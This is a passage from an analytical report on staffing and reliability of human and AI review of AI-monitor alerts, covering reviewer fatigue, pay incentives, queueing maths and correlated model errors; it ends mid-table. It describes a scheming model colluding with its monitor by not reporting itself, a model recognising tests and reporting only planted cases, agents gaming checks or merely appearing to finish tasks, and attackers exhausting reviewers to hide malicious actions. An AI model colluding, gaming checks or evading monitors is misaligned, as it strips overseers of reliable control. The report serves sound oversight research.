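People also miss frequent errors if an AI system presents its work as finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a fault that the tests didn't detect. The instructions included a warning that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

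Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that the tests didn't detect. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on repairs. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

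A wrong AI suggestion can make reviewers less accurate than they would be with no suggestion. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when they saw an AI suggestion. Accuracy could hardly have fallen that far unless the suggestions were wrong. A monitor that sends reviewers its own verdict along with a case may influence them similarly.

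### What an agent's records reveal

Reviewers who want to check an agent's work for themselves usually have to rely on its records. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes how scientists in a computational biology laboratory did this.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used data from a single fly instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

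For another task, the lead researcher had a much quicker check. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so on a graph of their positions one line should rise as the other falls. He could see at a glance whether the agent had analysed the right data. But the graph would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can happen because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. Quick checks like this save a lot of reading, but an expert has to design them and they catch only some kinds of error.

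Reading a full log is slow even when the task is simple. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) timed people as they checked the answers of a web-browsing agent. In one experiment, 12 employees of a technology firm took between six and a half and nine minutes per answer on average, depending on how the researchers summarised the agent's work. In the next, 12 other employees checked answers, half of which were wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes. They used either the ordinary record or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions,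 with links to the evidence.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 3.9 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence in those mistaken verdicts, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of accepted errors are calculated from the published averages. The new display didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the errors they accepted. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected fewer correct answers.

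The six minutes assumed for the example service are therefore realistic for a short task, but reviewers working at about that speed may miss many errors. Neither study timed the review of an agent that had worked for hours, as in Anthropic's break-ins, where each run lasted at least ten hours.

### Why better AI can make attention more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that employers must pay more for careful checking as AI systems improve. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company may then rationally limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

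Yin, Su and Li (2026) explain and extend the reasoning in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI system gets a case wrong with probability p, and a worker can either submit its answer unchanged or make an effort to check it. The employer can't see the effort and pays according to whether the final answer is right.

Suppose checking a case properly costs the worker effort worth $2 and always catches an error. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer by p, so a worker who earns a fixed sum for each correct answer will check only if:

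payment per correct answer × p ≥ $2

If the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, the payment has to be $20. At 1% it has to be $200, and at 0.1% it has to be $2,000.

Reviewing flags creates the same problem, and here the easy option is to dismiss them. A reviewer who dismissed all of the first monitor's flags unread would be right 99.1% of the time, so the service would have to pay about $220 per correct verdict to make reading them worthwhile. For the flags that remain after the second check, about $7 would be enough.

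More complicated pay rules don't remove the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that pay based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though it may not have to grow as fast as in the example. If the error rate fell from 10% to 0.001%, a fixed payment per correct answer would have to rise 10,000-fold. The minimum they prove for any accuracy-based rule rises only fivefold for a worker who doesn't mind risk, but they don't show that a rule could achieve this.

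In the model, workers know the AI system's error rate and care only about money and effort, and employers can't fine them for mistakes. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. Radiologists, for example, find most cancers even though very few mammograms show one. Employers can also observe some effort if they choose the right sign of it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who caught a fault spent longer on the task and more of that time without typing, probably because they were reading. How fast people typed and how far they moved the cursor did not predict whether they would catch it. The model is a good reason not to rely on accuracy bonuses when errors are rare, but it can't predict what reviewers will cost.

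### Reviewers with too many cases

Having many actions to review may also make people less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's steps stop paying close attention to them. This could help explain why so few of Anthropic's testers noticed the dangerous command among their approval prompts.

Security analysts who sort through alerts about possible break-ins have a similar problem. An attacker can set off a flood of alerts to exhaust the analysts and hide the real attack. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) cites work on this tactic but gives no figures for how much overloaded analysts miss. It then simulates the same effect for people who oversee coding agents.

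Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases, such as disguised commands and harmless actions that look alarming. Turan judged that 42 were safe to run automatically, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. A language model then stood in for three human reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one who followed rules strictly. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. If real reviewers differ as much, some of their apparent misses are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and a company has to spend time writing clearer rules.

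The fatigue simulation used a separate, very simple reviewer that makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied how many of the 125 actions the software escalated.

| Cases before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
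|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating everything was always worse than escalating 64% to 72% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Neither the reviewers nor their fatigue was based on measurements of people. The percentages also can't guide a real service, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and the simulated reviewer never rests. The example service escalates at most 0.1% of its traffic, but its reviewers could still be overloaded if there were too few of them.

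In a second simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions tired the reviewer enough to give the attack a 40% chance of getting through. When it escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it succeeded as often as it did at the 88% rate.

### Remedies and the labour they add

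Simple attempts to reduce misses have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more rare targets, which was to add short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they had found them. It also increased false alarms.

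#### Planted test cases

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planting extra targets throughout a task instead of in a single burst. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and telling the students afterwards that it had been there, helped them find more of the real Ts without a rise in false alarms. But when the students had to look for two letters, they improved mainly at finding the one the researchers planted more often. Planted errors would therefore do little to help reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody has foreseen.

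Reviewers may need to see errors frequently to keep catching them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Planted cases can also solve the pay problem. Yin and colleagues propose paying workers a bonus for each planted case they get right. If 5% of cases were planted and the bonus were $40, checking a case would earn $2 on average, no matter how accurate the AI system was. This works only if workers can't tell which cases are planted. An operator that already plants errors to measure its monitor's recall could leave the ones the monitor flags in the reviewers' queue, and so test the monitor and the reviewers at the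 same time.

#### Second readers

If two people each missed 30% of errors independently, together they would miss 9%. Experimental evidence for this benefit is mixed, according to Becker and colleagues. Two people who both expect to find nothing may miss the same cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases did not detect a larger share of cancers than double screening.

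The table shows what both remedies would add at the example service, assuming one planted case for every five real ones, six minutes per review and, as before, 15 minutes to make each planted case.

| Added work | With 29 cases a day | With 1,009 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing planted cases | 0.6 hours | 20 hours |
| Making planted cases | 1.5 hours | 50 hours |
| A second reader for every case | 2.9 hours | 101 hours |

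In the long queue, independent second readers would catch about 1.9 more errors a day, and each extra error caught would take 53 hours of review. In the short queue, if the first reader missed 10% of errors, second readers would catch 0.8 more a day, at under four hours each. Both remedies take far less reviewer time if false alarms are filtered out first.

#### Rotation, summaries and limits on load

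Reviewers can switch to other work before they tire without adding review hours, as long as that work is useful. Writing rules or making planted cases would give a tired reviewer a better break than auditing unflagged traffic, where errors are even rarer. Becker and colleagues suggest that planted cases could show when a person's performance drops and a break is due, which would let an operator base the schedule on evidence.

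Reviewers may also need practice without AI help. *The Institutional Window* contains a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people gain skill by dealing with the AI system's failures and lose it when they simply rely on the system. The share of cases they must work through themselves to stay skilled is:

minimum share = skill lost ÷ (skill gained per failure × failure rate + skill lost)

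As failures become rarer, this share approaches 100%. The paper puts it above 90% for radiologists, a level that would cancel most of the labour AI saves. The result depends on the assumption that people learn much less from checking correct answers than from diagnosing failures.

Better summaries save reading time, but someone has to write them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the highlights in their display by hand. If an AI system wrote them instead, it could leave out the step where the agent went wrong, and the reviewer would have to open the full record to notice.

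Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles per day requires either more reviewers or fewer cases. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case could get through 80 in an eight-hour day. If the operator set the limit at 50, the first monitor's 1,009 daily flags would require 21 reviewers instead of 13, though they could spend the rest of the day on other tasks. If the operator kept 13 reviewers under the same limit, it would have to leave about 360 flags a day unread or let software decide them.

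## How many reviewers does a given volume of alerts need?

If each case takes 30 minutes, the earlier estimate for a long agent task, rather than six, the example service needs about ten reviewers when two automated checks filter its flags and nearly 120 when only one does. These teams work day and night and open almost every case within half an hour. Dividing the daily hours of review by an eight-hour day gives only about two and 63 reviewers, because it doesn't account for night cover, leave or cases arriving in bunches.

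### From cases to people

The first step is to work out the load, which is the average number of reviewers who are busy at any moment:

load = cases per hour × hours per case

After both checks, about 28.55 cases a day reach human reviewers, or 1.19 an hour. If each case takes half an hour, the load is 0.595 erlangs (hours of work arriving per hour), so a single reviewer would be busy nearly 60% of the time. With only the first check, 1,009 cases a day reach reviewers and the load is 21 erlangs, enough to keep 21 reviewers continuously busy.

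The response target then determines the number of seats, as the next part explains. A seat is one reviewer position that the service keeps filled, whoever sits in it. APCO International's *Estimate Staffing For Coverage Positions*, a worksheet for emergency call centres, converts seats into people:

people = seats × hours of service ÷ hours that one person is available

A 40-hour week comes to 2,080 hours a year. APCO International gives 80 hours of vacation and 96 hours of sick leave as example allowances. If public holidays and training take another 136 hours, 1,768 remain, or an average of 34 a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 ÷ 34, or about five people.

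APCO International's rule of thumb gives a similar answer of 1.7 people per full-time position in a 24-hour operation, or 5.1 people per seat if a position means one eight-hour shift. But availability can be much lower. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that the city's emergency dispatchers were available for 58% of possible hours after training, leave, breaks and lunches. At that rate, a 40-hour week yields 23 hours of cover, and each seat takes about seven people. Breaks and lunches made up 45% of the lost time.

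APCO International's *Staffing Workbook* uses only this kind of arithmetic so that managers can explain their staffing needs. But managers can't use it to calculate how long cases will wait.

### How long cases wait

One seat has enough hours for all the cases that remain after two checks. But if three cases arrive within ten minutes, the third has to wait while the reviewer handles the first two, even if the reviewer was idle earlier.

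The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a new case has to wait. Zan, Hasenbein and Morton (2013), in *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty*, use it as the basis for their staffing models. With a load of a and n seats, it works as follows:

X = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)

chance of waiting = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X)

average wait = chance of waiting × review time ÷ (n − a)

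Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The terms before X in the second line represent the moments when 0, 1, and so on up to n − 1 reviewers are busy, and X represents the moments when all n are busy.

With one seat, an alert's chance of waiting equals the load, 59%, and the average wait is 0.595 × 30 ÷ 0.405, or 44 minutes. With two seats, X is 0.252, the chance of waiting is 0.252 ÷ 1.847, or 14%, and the average wait falls to about 3 minutes.

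Suppose the target is for reviewers to open 95% of cases within 30 minutes of an alert. (OpenAI's monitor may take up to 30 minutes to raise an alert.) The table shows the results for different numbers of seats.

| | Seats | Share of time busy | Average wait | Opened within 30 minutes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks, 29 cases a day | 1 | 59% | 44 minutes | 60% | 5 |
| | 2 | 30% | 3 minutes | 97% | 10 |
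| One check, 1,009 cases a day | 22 | 96% | 24 minutes | 71% | 109 |
| | 23 | 91% | 9 minutes | 92% | 114 |
| | 24 | 88% | 4 minutes | 98% | 119 |

### The minimum team for round-the-clock service

The second check reduces the number of cases 35-fold but the number of staff only 12-fold, from 119 to 10, because the service has to pay for two people on duty at all hours, however few cases arrive. For 70% of that time, they have no case to review. Even a perfect filter couldn't reduce the team below five if one person must always be on duty.

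Reviewers can still use the idle time if they have other work they can interrupt. Two seats provide 48 hours of reviewer time a day, and the cases take about 14. In the remaining time, roughly 34 hours, reviewers could audit up to 67 unflagged interactions at 30 minutes each.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. Under square-root staffing, a rule Zan and colleagues also use, the number of seats beyond the load grows with the square root of the load. The one-check team has three such seats for a load of 21. At ten times the load, it would need about ten to keep the chance of waiting roughly the same, making 220 seats in all instead of 240.

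Splitting a team by specialism has the opposite effect. If half the cases needed a biologist and the other half needed a security expert, each group would need its own seats. The small team would double to four seats and 20 people, but the large one would grow only from 24 seats to 26.

A small operator can avoid much of this cost by sharing reviewers with others. *Baseline for Security Operations*, from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), describes what an organisation with 50 to 200 staff might buy from an outside provider. It allows 120 hours a year for investigating incidents, at about 15 minutes each, and 80 hours for improving the detection software. That makes 200 hours, priced from A$40,000, compared with the 8,760 hours a year needed to staff one seat around the clock. The 120 hours cover 40 incidents a month, the low end of the guide's range,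 and 60 a month would take 180 hours.

If ten services like the example shared one team, 40 people filling eight seats could meet the target for all of them, whereas separate teams would need 100 people. However, the shared reviewers would need access to ten companies' records and knowledge of ten sets of rules.

Longer cases and slower targets change the numbers as follows.

| Review time and target | People with two checks | People with one check |
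|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, 95% opened within 30 minutes | 5 | 25 |
| 30 minutes, 95% opened within 30 minutes | 10 | 119 |
| 1 hour, 95% opened within 30 minutes | 20 | 233 |
| 30 minutes, reviewed by the next day | 4 | about 110 |

A next-day target removes the need for night cover, so it saves the small team six of its ten people. The large team saves only about 8%, because its reviewers are busy most of the time. A company with few alerts should therefore consider carefully which ones need an answer at night. If its system can automatically hold a dangerous action until morning, it may not need a night shift.

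### Why planning on the average fails

A manager who staffed the one-check service for its average load would fill 21 seats, but the load is slightly more than 21, so the backlog would keep growing. Two services with the same averages can have very different waits, even when both have more seats than their average load.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study people who review an AI system's work. They treat the review team as a single server, which here means one seat, and use a standard formula for the average wait:

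average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × (1 + variability) ÷ 2 × average review time

Variability is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. Erlang C assumes that it equals 1. The table applies the formula to the example service with two checks and one seat. The average review time is 30 minutes in every row.

| How review times vary | Variability | Average wait |
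|---|---|---|
| Every case takes exactly 30 minutes | 0 | 22 minutes |
| Many short cases and a few long ones, as Erlang C assumes | 1 | 44 minutes |
| Nine in ten take 10 minutes, and the tenth takes 3.5 hours | 4 | 110 minutes |

Most cases in the last row take only 10 minutes, but any case that arrives during a long one has to wait. Moving long investigations to a separate team would shorten the queue, though that team would also need staff.

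AI assistance can create this pattern. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that the check misses and that take much longer to repair later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, while variability rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes. AI drafts shorten waits only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At that rate, a team working by hand is so close to its limit that the time saved on the average task matters more than the added variability.

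#### Bursts and busy days

Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and sets off 60 extra alerts at once, which take 30 hours of reviewer time. If the two-seat team reviewed cases in order, the last of these alerts would wait about 15 hours, and the queue would take about 21 hours to clear because ordinary cases would keep arriving. With 24 seats, the last alert would wait little more than an hour, but the queue would still take about ten hours to clear because that team has only three seats' worth of spare time.

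A sustained surge hurts the larger team more. Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow* that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If cases at the example service rose by the same factor, the two-seat team's average wait would increase from 3 to about 54 minutes, while the 24-seat team would fall behind by 65 cases every hour.

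Daily patterns cause similar trouble. If half of the one-check service's cases arrived within the same eight hours, the load in that period would be 31.5, and with 24 seats about 120 cases would be waiting by the end of it. A manager who knew the pattern could fill 34 seats in those hours and 19 in the rest, which takes the same number of staff hours as 24 seats all day.

Managers often have to set staffing levels before they know how busy a day will be. On a day with 20% more cases than usual, there would be enough work to occupy 25 reviewers but only 24 seats, and the team would end the day with about 59 cases in the queue. Zan and colleagues emphasise that, for specialist teams, it also matters whether different kinds of case surge together. For example, a new attack tool might produce biology and security alerts at the same time, so neither team could help the other even if its members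 had the training.

#### Less checking when the queue is long

Reviewers can shorten a queue by checking less carefully. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is a rational choice, separate from fatigue, because each minute spent on one case delays all the others. A reviewer checks an AI draft only if:

chance of error > cost of a minute's delay ÷ (effectiveness of a minute's checking × loss from an error)

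When the researchers made risky drafts more common, the queue grew and delays did more harm. A draft was now worth checking only if its chance of error was at least 33%, up from 11%. Reviewers therefore passed more of the moderately risky drafts unread, just as these became more common.

The model's numbers are illustrative, but there is evidence that people behave this way. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A company that tracks only how long its cases wait could mistake such a decline in quality for an improvement.

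### When growing traffic outruns a team

Naito states the limit on human review as:

number of cases × review time per case ≤ available review time

If the left side grows by a fixed percentage each year while the team adds the same number of people each year, the left side eventually overtakes the right. This happens after t years, where:

(1 + g)ᵗ = s × (1 + h × t)

Here g is the annual growth of the work, s is the team's initial capacity divided by its initial work, and h is the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity.

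The two-seat team can handle a load of up to 2, 3.4 times its present load. If cases doubled every year and the company hired nobody, work would exceed capacity after 21 months. Adding a seat every year, which means hiring five people a year, would extend that to about three years. Slowing the growth in cases to 50% a year would have the same effect without any hiring.

Reviewers would miss the response target much sooner. An 18% rise in cases is enough to push the share opened within 30 minutes below 95%. If cases doubled every year, they would rise that much in about three months.

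Any one-off improvement in capacity or filtering only postpones the overload. Naito calculates that if work grows by 30% a year and the team doesn't otherwise grow, doubling the team delays the overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the work delays it by 11.4 years. By the same reasoning, the second check's 35-fold cut in cases offsets about five years of annual doubling. Filtering therefore delays the overload much longer than realistic hiring does, but the company has to find another large improvement before the five years are up.

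Naito then simulated 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates. With hiring and training alone, work exceeded capacity in year 5 in the median case. Adding limits on the number of submissions and extra hurdles for complex ones delayed this to year 8, but the advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to get around the complexity rules within about six years. When review time per case stayed constant, the limits prevented overload for the full 30 years.

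These dates are not forecasts for AI companies. Naito had patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind, where anyone can submit work and a person must answer for each decision. An AI company can change its monitor so that fewer cases reach people, and a growing company may be able to hire faster each year. But the result for constant review times is still relevant, because AI agents are taking on longer tasks. If the number of cases and the time per case each grew by 40% a year, the review work would almost double each year.

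Using AI to review cases in place of people helps an overloaded team only if it saves enough total time after counting the time spent on later repairs. With the times in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a team with 10% more work than it can handle would have to route 61% of its tasks through the AI system to catch up. A team with 20% more work than it can handle couldn't catch up even if it routed all of them.

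### Limits on each reviewer's load

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. When cases exceed that load, the operator must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Recruiting and training reviewers takes time, so in a sudden surge the operator would have to slow or pause agents.

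Reid and colleagues recommend tracking signs of overload, including the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each case, and how often reviewers catch planted errors. Naito suggests using similar records to find the workload at which mistakes begin to rise, then setting the limit safely below it. Neither gives a number of cases that would suit every team.

Suppose the example service limited each reviewer to 12 half-hour cases per eight-hour shift, or 36 per seat per day. The two-seat team could review 72 cases a day, far more than its usual 29. The burst of 60 extra alerts would bring the day's total to 89, so the operator would have to slow or pause some agents, or leave 17 cases for the next day. The one-check team would need 29 seats and about 143 people to stay within the limit, compared with 119 people to meet the response target. A large team can therefore need more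 people to stay within a workload limit than to respond on time.

An escalation rule can easily break such a limit if its designer ignores the reviewers. Turan, whose simulation of tired reviewers appears earlier, also calculated which rule would give the lowest total penalty for errors if reviewers never tired. The penalty for letting a forbidden action through was 50 times that for a false alarm, and on the deliberately difficult test set the rule with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything.

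Naito would cap the team's total review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished cases over. This protects the reviewers but not the people waiting for a decision. By Little's law, the average delay equals the backlog divided by the number of cases finished per day. A backlog of 57 cases at the two-check service would mean a delay of about two days, and the delay would keep growing if new work stayed above the cap.

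The two proposals differ on how to decide what people review. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave the rest to people. Naito objects that software can misjudge content and that having people judge it uses up the time the cap was meant to protect. Naito would therefore count simple features, such as pages or patent claims. For AI agents, counting alone seems too crude, since deleting a database can take one short command. Simple rules about what an agent is allowed to access could identify many risky actions without a judgement about content.

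An AI company can pause its own research agents more easily than a patent office can turn away applicants, and the agents' work can wait. Pausing customers' agents interrupts paid work, so a company is more likely to raise the alert threshold instead. Nobody outside the company would see that change.

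## Which review work cannot be passed to another AI?

An operator whose reviewers can't keep up could hand their cases to another AI model. In several recent tests, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but did much worse on rare violations and vague rules. Even if an AI reviewer were very accurate, people would still have to check it against answers that don't come from similar models, and European law requires a person to be involved in some decisions.

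### AI reviewers and people on the same cases

Software can read every record without tiring or burning out, whereas Srikumar and Nguyen say 71% of staff in security operations centres burn out. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, described earlier, paid testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check caught the same share however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Adding the testers to the software would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Trained reviewers would probably have added more than people who were clicking through prompts.

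AI review is also cheap. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well six models and professional moderators found content that advertisers avoid, such as drugs or war injuries, in 1,500 social media videos. The moderators cost $974, or 65 cents a video, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $56, or under 4 cents. Gemini caught 98% of the risky videos and the moderators 97%, but 16% of the videos that Gemini flagged were harmless, compared with 2% for the moderators. The study probably overstates the moderators' accuracy, because a senior colleague judged it by checking a sample of their work. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, and the models are now old.

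More recent tests compare AI reviewers' verdicts with people's. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an AI agent had completed 60 steps of healthcare paperwork. They agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, and with an AI judge equally often. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether chatbot answers broke a given rule. They agreed with each other on 88.9% of cases and with an AI judge on 86.7%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) found that an AI judge came closer to the average human rating than individual crowdworkers did, though the crowdworkers often knew little about the subject.

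When violations are rare, an AI reviewer can agree with people on most runs and still miss most of the violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) had two people and a committee of three leading models look for broken rules in 30 agent runs. The people settled on five violations, and the committee found one of them. The committee still agreed with the people on 24 runs, but a reviewer who approved every run without reading it would have agreed on 25. Five violations are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and the people may also have made mistakes, since they initially disagreed on three runs.

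AI reviewers also struggle with long records. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' judgments with the majority view of three people on 200 coding-agent runs. The models did well on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had used excessive resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track all its actions through a long log. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

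AI reviewers can also improve quickly. After Apollo Research found attacks that the check in Claude Code missed, Anthropic gave the check more information about the code it was protecting. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only with errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same true and false claims. They calculate the chance that both models get a false claim wrong as:

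chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

The table applies the formula to an earlier example, in which two monitors read all of the example service's traffic. The service has 10 harmful interactions a day, of which one monitor misses 10% and the other misses 5%.

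| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | One harmful interaction missed every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5% | 20 days |
| 0.26 (different families) | 2.2% | 4.5 days |
| 0.36 (same family) | 2.9% | 3.5 days |

Choosing the second model from another family therefore helps much less than true independence would. In the study itself, the benefit was even smaller. Under one way of reading the verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims if they were from the same family and 8.9% if they were from different families. Under another, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation.

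Better models may share more mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

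Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models provides:

independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how pairs of sentences were related, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those mistakes may reflect ambiguous questions, since Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

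There is a similar gap in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies show that an operator shouldn't close a case just because several models agree. They mostly used questions with fixed answers, so they can't establish how strongly errors correlate between monitors that read agents' work.

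People don't always catch what software misses either. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Human reviewers add most when they pay close attention or have information the models lack, such as what a customer authorised.

### Can a model monitor its own kind?

A model that reviews a copy of itself might deliberately protect it, in addition to making the same mistakes by accident. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring its coding agents, a reader objected that a scheming model could choose not to report itself.

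Marcus Williams, who works on this monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that the company needed to watch for such collusion and measure it, but he thought it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most powerful models. Several monitors, including older models, check each agent's record, and the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes mostly from agents that try too hard to complete their task or to appear to complete it. He also argued that the models seem unable to control their written reasoning, so a monitor should be able to see them planning to evade it.

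This is a reasonable answer for the misbehaviour OpenAI has found, but most of that evidence comes from the monitors themselves. If the monitors were colluding, OpenAI would also see few signs of scheming. Using older models makes collusion less likely, though Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to share more errors. A more independent check would be to plant known misbehaviour and see whether the monitor reports it, although a model that recognised the test could report only the planted cases.

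Models can also judge their own work leniently without any hidden plan. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions, such as changes to code. The models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when they saw it in a new conversation. In one test, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

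Operators can avoid most of this bias by starting a new conversation for the monitor. They also have to test the monitor in the same setup they will use in practice. The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had just taken, so a test on prepared examples could make a self-checking agent look safer than it is.

Other evidence suggests that researchers have overstated models' preference for their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the answer came from another model, so most of it reflected uncertainty on hard questions. Only about half of the earlier findings they retested were still statistically significant.

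If an agent makes a mistake because it doesn't understand the task, a monitor built on an equally capable model may miss the mistake for the same reason. Using a different model doesn't fully solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct against 41%).

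### Which tasks still need people?

"Human review" covers several kinds of work, and a better AI model would help with some of them much more than others.

| Work | Main barrier to leaving it to AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting flags | Ability, on long or unusual cases | Check a sample of the dismissed cases |
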